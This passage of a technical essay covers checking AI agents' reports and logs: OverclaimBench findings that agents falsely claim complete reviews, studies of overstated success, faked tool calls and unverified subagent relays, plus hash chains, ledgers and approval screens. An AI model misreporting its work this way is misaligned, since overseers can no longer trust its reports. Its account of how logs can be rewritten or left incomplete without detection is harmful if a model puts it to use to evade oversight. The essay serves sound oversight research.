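According to the last line, the 14:10 run covered only the refund page, so "all tests" means 12 of the 240 tests. The report's sentence is true of that run, and an overseer who saw only the report would have no reason to doubt it.

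The record has no "wasDerivedFrom" line for the sentence, because nobody observed which output it was based on. W3C points out that using one thing while making another doesn't prove that the second was derived from the first. A painter may mix a colour and never apply it to the canvas. Similarly, a harness can record everything in the model's context, but not which parts shaped a particular sentence.

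The record also has an author, so W3C allows a set of provenance statements, called a bundle, to count as an entity with its own provenance. If the agent wrote all nine lines, they lengthen its report but don't independently confirm it.

### What PROV-AGENT adds

The original PROV model has no terms for prompts or for calls to a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them, treating an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, tool runs and model calls as types of activity, and prompts and responses as types of entity. It also records which language model the agent called and with what settings. A programmer marks each tool with one line of code and calls the language model through a wrapper. The software then stores the inputs and outputs automatically, so the agent doesn't write this record.

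Souza and colleagues designed it with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. For each printed layer, a simulation predicts the results of several control settings, another program scores them, and an agent chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so a mistake in layer 2 can spread through the whole part. An engineer who notices a surprising choice can trace it back to the prompt, response and sensor data behind it, and forward to the later layers it affected. The published evaluation ran example queries on an imitation of this process. It shows that the queries are possible, but doesn't measure how much faster they help anyone find an error.

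In the lamp shop, such a record would automatically link the status report to the test output. But the recording code is part of the same program as the tool, so an agent with permission to edit that program could remove the recording code.

### Four possible writers

The further a writer is from the agent's control, the less its account depends on the agent being right.

| Writer | What its account can establish | What it cannot establish |
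|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its own summary | What the agent claims, and where to look for evidence | That any of it happened |
| The harness, in its record of the run | Which tools it ran and what they returned | What changed outside the harness |
| A gateway that actions must pass through | Which requests passed, and that there were no others if no other route exists | What the receiving service did with them |
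| A separate measurement of the result | The state of the result at one moment, for the properties measured | How the result came about, or anything not measured |

An agent's summary is still useful because it can explain what a change was for and point to the relevant files. An overseer should treat the description on an approval screen the same way if the model supplied it.

The harness's record is better evidence, but only where it contains output from tools. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives the example of a program that accepts an agent's work if the agent's text contains the words "tests: pass". The harness may then show a green tick, although the agent is still the only source for the claim that the tests passed. The record can also have gaps, which comparing it with a second record may reveal.

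A gateway is a program outside the agent's control that handles every action of a certain kind. The shop could give the card company's key to a gateway instead of to the agent. If the agent then reported that it had made no real refunds during testing, the gateway's list of requests could confirm this. The harness's record couldn't confirm it, because a script that the agent ran might have sent a refund without showing it in its output. But if the gateway had forwarded a refund of $40, only the card company would know whether the customer received it. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that other agents have built, and routes every call to a language model through a gateway that the evaluators own, which ensures that all the agents use the same model.

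The shop's build server could measure the result separately by running all 240 tests on the code that is due to go live. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a similar check for individual claims. Each claim must give the location of its source, and a verifier fetches the content from there. If an agent claims that a savings goal is $20,000, the verifier compares that with the stored value. If the verifier can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim as unsupported, though the claim may still be true.

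*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten code fixes that agents in a working system had reported. The check looked for the code named in each claim and for a call to it in the program. Four claims failed. In two of them, the agent had given the wrong location, so the fix may have existed elsewhere. Ten claims are too few to estimate a failure rate.

A check run on a separate machine still depends partly on the agent if the agent wrote the tests. The build server can confirm that the tests passed, but the agent decided what they cover. Romanchuk and Bondar note that automated checks show that the existing tests pass, not that they are sufficient.

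### OverclaimBench

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with records of what the agents had read. Their test, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a set of files and write a one-page brief. It has five scenarios:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files)
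- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files)

Each set contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. All the files in a scenario fit within every proprietary model's context limit. The instructions did not pressure the agent to hide anything, and they included a request to state the scope of its review.

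The researchers ran each of twelve models 20 times per scenario. Eight were proprietary models running in their makers' own harnesses, and four were open-weight models running in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

OverclaimBench counted a file as "touched" if at least one line found in no other file appeared in a tool result, whether the main agent or a subagent had requested it. Even by this lenient criterion, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. In another such run, GPT-5.6-sol wrote that it had read all 240 proofs, but it had seen only 57% of the lines. The benchmark counted that run as complete, so its figures understate how often agents skip material.

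A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the reports from the 774 incomplete runs. Using each report and a list of touched and untouched files, it decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of report misleading. Agents gave misleading reports in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one release check, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them, including one that contained a planted defect.

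| Type of run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 2% when they hadn't. The runs that admitted gaps missed even more, but their readers knew the review was incomplete, while someone who reads a false claim of completeness has no reason to look further.

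Using a model as the judge introduces some uncertainty. The researchers had Opus 4.8 judge each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or merely failed to mention the gap, a distinction that doesn't affect the 80.4%. The judge's consistency doesn't establish that its verdicts are correct, and three of the twelve models it judged come from the same company as the judge. The 67.9% doesn't depend on the judge, because a program computed it from the transcripts.

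The rates also depend on the tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the figures to all agent work.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from a random sample of ordinary programming sessions. Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A separate set of 339 claims, which agents withdrew when users challenged them, falls into four categories that overlap slightly.

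| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally. It still hung. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent named one audio component as the cause of a silence, but no test had isolated it. |
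| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent edited a list on a settings page and reported that a card on another page would change. |

Reports that credit a result to the wrong version belong to the last category. Among reports that overstated success, the largest group claimed the work was complete when the agent had left out some required part. In many of these reports, the agent described real edits and tests that had passed, but claimed more than that work had established.

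Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were 3 messages and 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. These times exclude the time the user spent reading, thinking and typing, so corrections took longer in total. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

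Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records that preceded it. Its instructions draw on the four categories. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. For unfaithful claims, F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors found.

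For an overseer, FaithDetector's remaining errors are easier to interpret than its scores. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for the baseline. About one in 30 of the claims it didn't flag was unfaithful, compared with one in ten for the baseline. It also raised some unnecessary alarms, such as flagging an agent for not confirming that a file existed when the installation command normally creates that file.

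The sample comes from developers who agreed to share sessions from public projects, so the rate may differ inside companies. Wang and colleagues found a lower rate with a narrower test that counted only claims of completion contradicted by the agent's own records. Such claims appeared in 9 of 61 final reports. No report that admitted partial failure was contradicted in this way. But when agents added features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 resulting agents misreported the outcomes of their own actions.

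### Why these errors need no intent to deceive

Smyth et al. and Yang et al. both compare a report with a record, so they don't have to decide what a model intended. Ordinary causes can explain many of the errors. For example, an agent may write its report after compaction has removed a failed test from its context, or take a successful edit as proof that a feature works.

An agent can also misdescribe something that is still in its context. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to check, some runs approved it and restated the faulty step in its correct form. These runs also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof in the file.

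Training may add to the problem. If a grader sees only the final report, it may reward a convincing claim of completion as highly as completed work, and on a long task, making the claim takes much less effort than doing the work. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but OpenAI gave a similar one for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

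None of this rules out deliberate deception. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. In such a case, an overseer can't use the transcript to check the report and needs a gateway or a separate measurement.

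### Claims relayed from subagents

Suppose the shop's lead agent asks a subagent to test the refund page. The subagent replies, "Refunds work. I did not test discount codes." The lead agent then writes, "Refunds work," based only on the subagent's message. An overseer who reads both messages may mistake them for two pieces of evidence when there is only one. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's own description of Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

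In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six models to use subagents or prohibited it. With subagents, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of runs. Agents also reported more of the planted defects (70%, up from 50%), and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. An overseer is therefore better off when the agent delegates, but has even less reason to trust a report that doesn't mention any gaps.

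Caveats such as "I did not test discount codes" easily disappear as messages pass from one agent to another. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave models messages that claimed an action was authorised and marked the claim as unverified. The models' summaries failed to convey that the claim was unverified in 10% to 13% of cases, and their condensed notes for later use failed to do so in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Other models, asked to approve or refuse the action, then often approved risky actions that they had refused when the mark was visible. Instructing them to distrust unverified claims helped some models but made others refuse legitimate requests. The models that wrote the notes were small, and larger ones may preserve such caveats more often.

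Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim. In the lamp shop, the harness could keep separate fields for the claim, its source ("subagent 2") and who had checked it ("nobody"). A model could shorten the claim, but the harness would copy the other fields unchanged.

### Reasoning summarised by another model

Some products display a summary of the agent's reasoning, written by a second model. The summary is only indirect evidence of why the agent did something, though an overseer might take it for a direct view. Smyth and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that the reasoning text can leave out what drove an answer. The second model receives only this text, so even a perfect summary would repeat the omission. PROV-AGENT's records have the same limit, because when an engineer asks for the reasoning behind a decision, the system retrieves the model's written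 response.

The second model can also add errors. Suppose the reasoning reads, "The discount test failed earlier. The new code probably fixes it." The summary might read, "Confirmed that the new code fixes the discount test." Hu's experiments show how easily a summary can lose this kind of uncertainty, although they concerned messages between agents, not displayed reasoning.

Such a summary can still reveal a problem. If it includes a plan to skip the slow tests, the overseer has good reason to check whether the agent ran them. The overseer still needs the test program's output to confirm any claim in the summary that the tests passed. The display should name the model that wrote the summary and link to the original text where the provider makes it available.

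### When nobody can read the full record

One argument for giving overseers summaries is that they can't read everything. Romanchuk and Bondar make the strongest version of this argument. They compare the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval with the rate at which a person can properly check them. When agents produce decisions much faster than a person can check them, the person still signs off but no longer understands what they are approving. They argue that adding automated checks can make this worse, because reviewers look at the growing number of passed checks instead of the code. Their argument is theoretical, with no measurements. They recommend making someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system, instead of for each decision.

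Overseers have limited time to check reports. If agents produce 40 reports a day and a full check takes half an hour, checking them all would take 20 hours. The test program can supply a summary instead of the agent. A result such as "239 passed, 1 failed" is shorter than most status reports and doesn't depend on the agent. The agent can still explain the purpose of its changes, which no test program can do.

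The overseer can also check only the claims that a decision depends on. If each check takes three minutes, checking one such claim in each of 40 reports takes two hours. By fully checking a random sample of reports, the shop can learn whether its agents' reports are generally reliable, but not whether today's release is safe. If 37% of reports contain an unfaithful claim, a random sample of five has about a 90% chance of including at least one such report.

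### Naming the verifier

The word "verified" on a screen may refer to a test run, a second model's opinion or the agent's own statement. Shi and DiFranzo found that only 4 of the 63 public documents they examined made clear that the checker was independent of the agent. They propose that documentation should state who or what does the checking, what evidence the checker receives, how this differs from the evidence the agent used, and what happens if the check fails. The lamp shop's screen could do this in a few lines:

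```
Payment tests: 239 passed, 1 failed
Run by: build server, 14:30, commit 9b07
Tests: the shop's own set, which the agent cannot edit
Result: release blocked
```

An agent's own check can have a label too, if it was a real one. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running a test or querying a service as verification, but not a statement such as "looks correct". A narrow check verifies only the property it tests, so an acceptable label would be "Agent ran 12 refund-page tests, all passed" rather than "verified by agent".

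A name alone may give false comfort, since "verified by review agent" adds little if that agent uses the same model and has read only the first agent's summary. More labels could also become more of the green ticks that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. The shop should therefore label the few claims that decide a release, and make the unchecked ones stand out instead of leaving them blank. In Hu's main test, most models approved an action about as readily when the claim had no label as when it was labeled "verified".

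The harness should take each label from the verifier's output, because an agent can write "verified by the build server" as easily as "all tests pass". If the build server hadn't run the tests, the shop's screen would show the agent's sentence with the note "agent's claim, not checked".

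## Whether the log is complete and unaltered

A test result from the build server is of little use to an overseer if someone can edit the log that stores it or if the harness never logs it. A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the harness wrote them. It is complete if every event it is supposed to cover has an entry.

A log can have integrity without being complete. If the lamp shop's storage service drops a batch of entries, the remaining ones are still unaltered. An entry may also be false from the start, so Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows a further test from financial auditing called occurrence, which checks whether the recorded events happened. Good techniques for protecting integrity have existed for decades, but completeness is harder to check because a missing entry usually leaves nothing to examine.

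### A hash chain with three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the digest of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, computes each entry's digest from the previous digest, a sequence number and the entry's content in a standard form:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, i, contentᵢ)

H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed starting value, the word "GENESIS". For the lamp shop's tests, the chain might look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

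| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, ran 240 payment tests, 1 failed | GENESIS | a41c |
| 2 | 14:06, edited the refund code | a41c | 7d02 |
| 3 | 14:10, ran 12 refund-page tests, all passed | 7d02 | e93b |

A program checks the log by recomputing every digest from the beginning and reporting the first mismatch. If someone changes entry 1 to "0 failed" to hide the failure, the program computes 58f6 instead of a41c. If they also replace the stored digest with 58f6, entry 2 still refers to a41c. Deleting entry 2 leaves entry 3 referring to a digest that no remaining entry has.

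The last entry is less secure because no later entry refers to it. Someone could delete it, or change it and recompute its digest, and the chain would still be valid. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them and missed only those at the very end.

A person who can write to the whole log can change entry 1 and recompute all three digests, giving 58f6, c3a0 and 1b7e. The chain is still valid, even though the history it records is false. Signing the entries prevents this only if that person doesn't have the signing key, and whoever runs the harness usually has it.

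A checkpoint exposes the rewrite. If the shop sent its accountant the message "3 entries, latest digest e93b" at 14:11, the accountant can later see that the third entry now has the digest 1b7e. The accountant doesn't need to read the log or understand the tests. A checkpoint on another of the shop's servers would be weaker evidence, because the same people may control the log and the checkpoint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log that an operator keeps within its own systems. A checkpoint protects only the entries before it, so a shop that deposits one every hour leaves up to an hour of recent entries open to rewriting.

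No checkpoint helps if the harness never recorded the 14:00 test run. The log would then contain an edit followed by 12 passing tests, and both the chain and the accountant's checkpoint would be valid. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding harness. They added a hash chain to aider's log and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 because aider computed the digests from whatever it wrote.

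### Logs that outsiders can check

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for website certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check which cryptographic key belongs to a website. Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure used earlier to compare two sets of files, and publishes the root. Anyone who has the root can check the log without downloading all of it.

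An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. If the shop kept a log of eight entries this way, the proof for entry 6 would consist of the digests H5, H7-8 and H1-4. The overseer's software computes the digest of entry 6 and combines it with H5 to get H5-6. It combines that with H7-8 to get H5-8, then with H1-4 to get the root, which it compares with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

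A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with all the entries of a shorter one, unchanged. If the overseer saved the root when the log had six entries and it now has eight, the log server can send the digests H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8. Combining the first two gives the old root, and combining all three gives the new one. If someone had altered any of the first six entries, the server could not feasibly find digests that give both roots. With a simple hash chain, the overseer's software would have to recompute the hash of every entry since the last checkpoint.

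A dishonest log server can still keep two histories, showing the overseer a log with the failed test and an auditor one without it. Both would receive valid proofs for the version they saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks, and neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree detected any of them. Comparing the forked logs with roots already published from the original log detected all ten. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) notes that somebody has to make that comparison, so at least two independent parties must have roots to compare.

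A witness is an independent party that stores the latest root it has accepted. When the log grows, the witness asks for a consistency proof, which shows that the new log only adds to the old one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. The overseer's software then rejects any root without enough signatures. If there are three witnesses and the software requires two signatures, any two accepted roots share at least one witness, so two conflicting histories could both pass only if a shared witness were dishonest or compromised. But witnesses see only digests, so they can't tell whether an entry is false or missing.

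### Comparing the log with a second record

Harnesses can lose log entries without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, as released. It can handle only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply with an instruction to send just one, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log lacked replies that the harness had rejected for this or one other reason, yet the remaining entries read like an orderly and complete account.

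Careful reading doesn't reliably show whether such logs have been altered. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 logs, then asked models and people to judge whether the changed logs and the originals had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

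A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness that stored every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. The harness had omitted any item that appeared only in the ledger, and had invented or changed any that appeared only in the log. The comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a further test with GPT-5.5, under rules fixed before the runs began, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It reported missing entries in 15 of those 84, but SWE-agent had really omitted them.

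The ledger needs to cover both the model's messages and the processes. In another experiment, a program changed the output of a failed test to "passed" before the model or the log received it, so the ledger's copy of the messages contained the same false result. But the ledger had also stored the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If the lamp shop's harness altered the discount test's output in this way, a ledger of only the model's messages would support the false report.

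The final tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has only its exit code, and a change to the output's wording can go unnoticed. The test runs also lasted seven minutes at most, far less than many real tasks. Whoever keeps the ledger could alter it too, but here the model provider had its own copies of the 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and all of them matched the ledger exactly.

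None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A company that uses one of these frameworks and wants such a log has to add it.

### What it takes to settle a claim about an agent

Companies often describe their agents in broad terms, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim auditable only if the people involved specify four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

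- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

Neither "our agent is safe" nor the lamp shop's claim that "we test every release" can be audited as worded. An auditable version of the shop's claim would be "every release in October passed all 240 payment tests on the exact commit released", which an auditor could check against the build server's results and the hosting service's list of releases.

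The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and all of them complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates this with a case constructed for teaching, in which no real agent ran. A firm's agent emails documents to people outside the firm. The policy says that before the agent sends an attachment, a signed-in person must approve a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. The claim is that all such emails in March met this policy. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records the deliveries. The case passes through five states of evidence:

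| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant beforehand | This email complied, but the others still need checking |
| C | The gateway delivered another email after a user confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server has no grant for it | The claim is contradicted |
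| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and valid, and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state C, the absence of a grant proves a violation only if the server's log is complete for the relevant period. In state D the log is incomplete, so an auditor who reported a violation might be blaming the agent for a lost file. In state E, the valid chain doesn't show who sent the fourth email. The agent may have sent it without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

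Zhao concludes from this case that a verdict of "supported" must meet three conditions. An independent record has to show whether the agent's log covers every action. The evidence of approval must concern the details of each action, such as the recipient, and must come from a writer other than the agent. An auditor has to check completeness separately from integrity.

The paper proves, under a stated model, that a verdict of "supported" is impossible without these conditions. The model assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents any, and that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. It also requires that a verdict rule never be wrong.

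The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with grants. In the other, it also sent a third without a grant and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same two entries either way. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". Signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because they cover only those two entries.

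The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is questionable, given the false sentences in aider's logs. Dropping this assumption wouldn't make a verdict of "supported" easier to reach, since it only adds histories that fit the same records, but it would weaken a verdict of "contradicted" that rested on the agent's log alone. Requiring a rule never to be wrong is also stricter than ordinary auditing, which samples records and accepts some risk of error. Zhao does not cover sampling and has not tested the method on real audits.

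### Two designs for agent records

Two systems from 2026 apply these techniques to agents. Zhang built PunkGo, a recorder for people who run agents on their own computers. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed theirs for disputes between organisations, for example when something goes wrong after one company's agent hands a task to another's.

| | Right to History (PunkGo) | Agent Flight Recorder |
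|---|---|---|
| What it records | Who acted, the type of action, its target, content and time; for commands, also the exit code and digests of the input and output | The proposed action, policy checks, human approval, the command run, its effects, the sources and code used, and who delegated the task |
| Who controls the log and keys | A recording program on the user's computer keeps the log and exports signed roots | The operator holds the encryption keys and publishes roots on a public blockchain |
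| Typical time per action | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds | About 0.05 milliseconds, or roughly 30 when it prepares a checkpoint |
| Size and cost | 448 bytes for an inclusion proof from 10,000 entries | 512 bytes per event, and about $2.30 in blockchain fees per 100,000 events |

The times are not directly comparable. PunkGo also checks permissions and saves each action to a database, while the Flight Recorder figures come mainly from simulated events. Either delay would be negligible next to a test run that takes minutes. Long logs are a bigger problem for PunkGo, because it loads every stored digest to produce a proof. Producing a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries, and Zhang gave up on a test with 100,000.

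The $2.30 estimate is for one checkpoint per 100 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, at assumed prices. On Ethereum itself, the same checkpoints would cost $6,885. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile only when the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone neutral to hold the checkpoints. The lamp shop could have its accountant hold them instead. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a hash chain with storage that nobody can overwrite.

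Neither system guarantees that every event reaches the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this is not a goal, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. Zhang lists "completeness" among PunkGo's properties, but it covers only permitted actions that an agent submits and has the budget for. The agent runs commands itself and then reports the results, so it could run one without reporting it, or report a false result. PunkGo also doesn't log rejected actions by default, so an overseer would see no sign that an agent had tried ten times to edit a forbidden file.

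### Privacy, storage and trust in the recorder

A detailed log of the lamp shop's agent would contain customers' names, addresses and orders. Customers may have a legal right to have this data erased, which conflicts with a log that nobody can alter. Designers usually resolve this by keeping only digests in the log and storing the encrypted content separately. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content after a set period and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain stays valid because its digests don't depend on the encrypted copy.

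An unprotected digest of a refund amount can reveal the amount. Refunds are usually small, so someone who has the digest could hash every possible amount until one matched. The shop can prevent this by mixing a random value into the data before hashing it, provided that it erases the random value too.

Destroying the encryption keys instead of the content requires similar care. The Flight Recorder derives each event key from a batch key, and each batch key from one master secret. This lets the operator give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting an event key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because software can derive the event key again. The same applies to a batch key while the master secret exists. They leave open whether destroying keys satisfies data protection law.

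Storage is a smaller problem. At 512 bytes per event, 100,000 events take up about 51 megabytes, although the encrypted content needs more. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, but in practice it took up 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their entire log at every step and the ledger kept each version.

The most serious objection is that the overseer has to trust the recorder. An attacker who takes over the computer that writes the log can falsify new entries, and only those before the last checkpoint remain protected. Running the recorder on a separate computer helps against a misbehaving agent, but the overseer then has to trust whoever runs that computer. Specialised hardware could attest that the recorder is running unmodified software, though Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work. Another option is to divide the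 records among parties with little reason to collude. The lamp shop's staff would then have to alter the harness's log, the gateway's list of requests and the card company's records to hide a real refund.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The lamp shop's coding agent would probably not qualify.

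*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, to monitoring it after it goes on the market, and to monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

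Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, the date still given in Zhang's February 2026 paper, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

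Neither article sets a limit on how old an overseer's information may be. A log that reaches the screen an hour late could satisfy Article 12, although it might make the monitoring required by Article 14 ineffective. Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains, checkpoints or an independent log writer, or specify how to check for missing events. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

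Voluntary guidance goes somewhat further. After an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus report with ten principles for managing agents. One is auditability, which means authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. The report recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The Flight Recorder omits this reasoning by design, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid logging it. The report also recommends that organisations using agents protect their logs and make tampering evident. It doesn't recommend keeping a second, independent record, so the log in state E, with its valid chain and missing email, could meet the recommendation on protecting logs.

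## Whether the approval screen shows the real action

Unlike a log, an approval screen describes an action that hasn't happened yet, so the overseer has no test result or second record to check the description against. When the lamp shop's agent asks to send a customer a refund, the employee sees a few lines of text and two buttons. If the software sends a different refund from the one described, the employee has approved a payment without seeing its actual details.

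### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures met this problem in the 1990s. Unlike someone signing a sheet of paper they have just read, a person signing digitally reads a screen while a device computes the signature from a string of bits, which may not match what the screen shows. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. Weber's *See What You Sign*, a paper on secure signature systems, dates from the same year.

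The approval screen must show what the signature covers, and nobody who would gain from a mismatch between the two may control the software that produces the screen.

What a signer sees can differ from what a document contains, even if no one has tampered with it. Scheibelhofer (2001), in *What You See Is What You Sign*, gives two examples: white text on a white background, and a small program inside a document that changes the text depending on the date. Both are possible because formats such as Word and PDF mix content with instructions for displaying it. He proposes that people sign a file that holds only the content, and that a separate file, called a stylesheet, turn that content into a readable page. A trusted authority would sign the stylesheet to certify that it displays documents of that type accurately. If a ministry issued the stylesheet for sales contracts, even the person who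 drafted a contract couldn't influence how it looked on the screen.

Scheibelhofer requires the display to be complete, unambiguous and comprehensible. Software that can't show everything in a document must reject it or at least warn the signer. He argues that showing the raw data wouldn't remove the need for interpretation, because even a row of ones and zeros is only one way of presenting the data, and most people can't use it.

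Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong" for a similar reason. A signer sees only one possible representation of the bits, never the bits themselves. In practice, the principle depends on the software that translates the bits and on what that software leaves out. Soderstrom (2014), in *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents*, examined a sample of real applications and concluded that the problem was still open.

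### The Bybit theft

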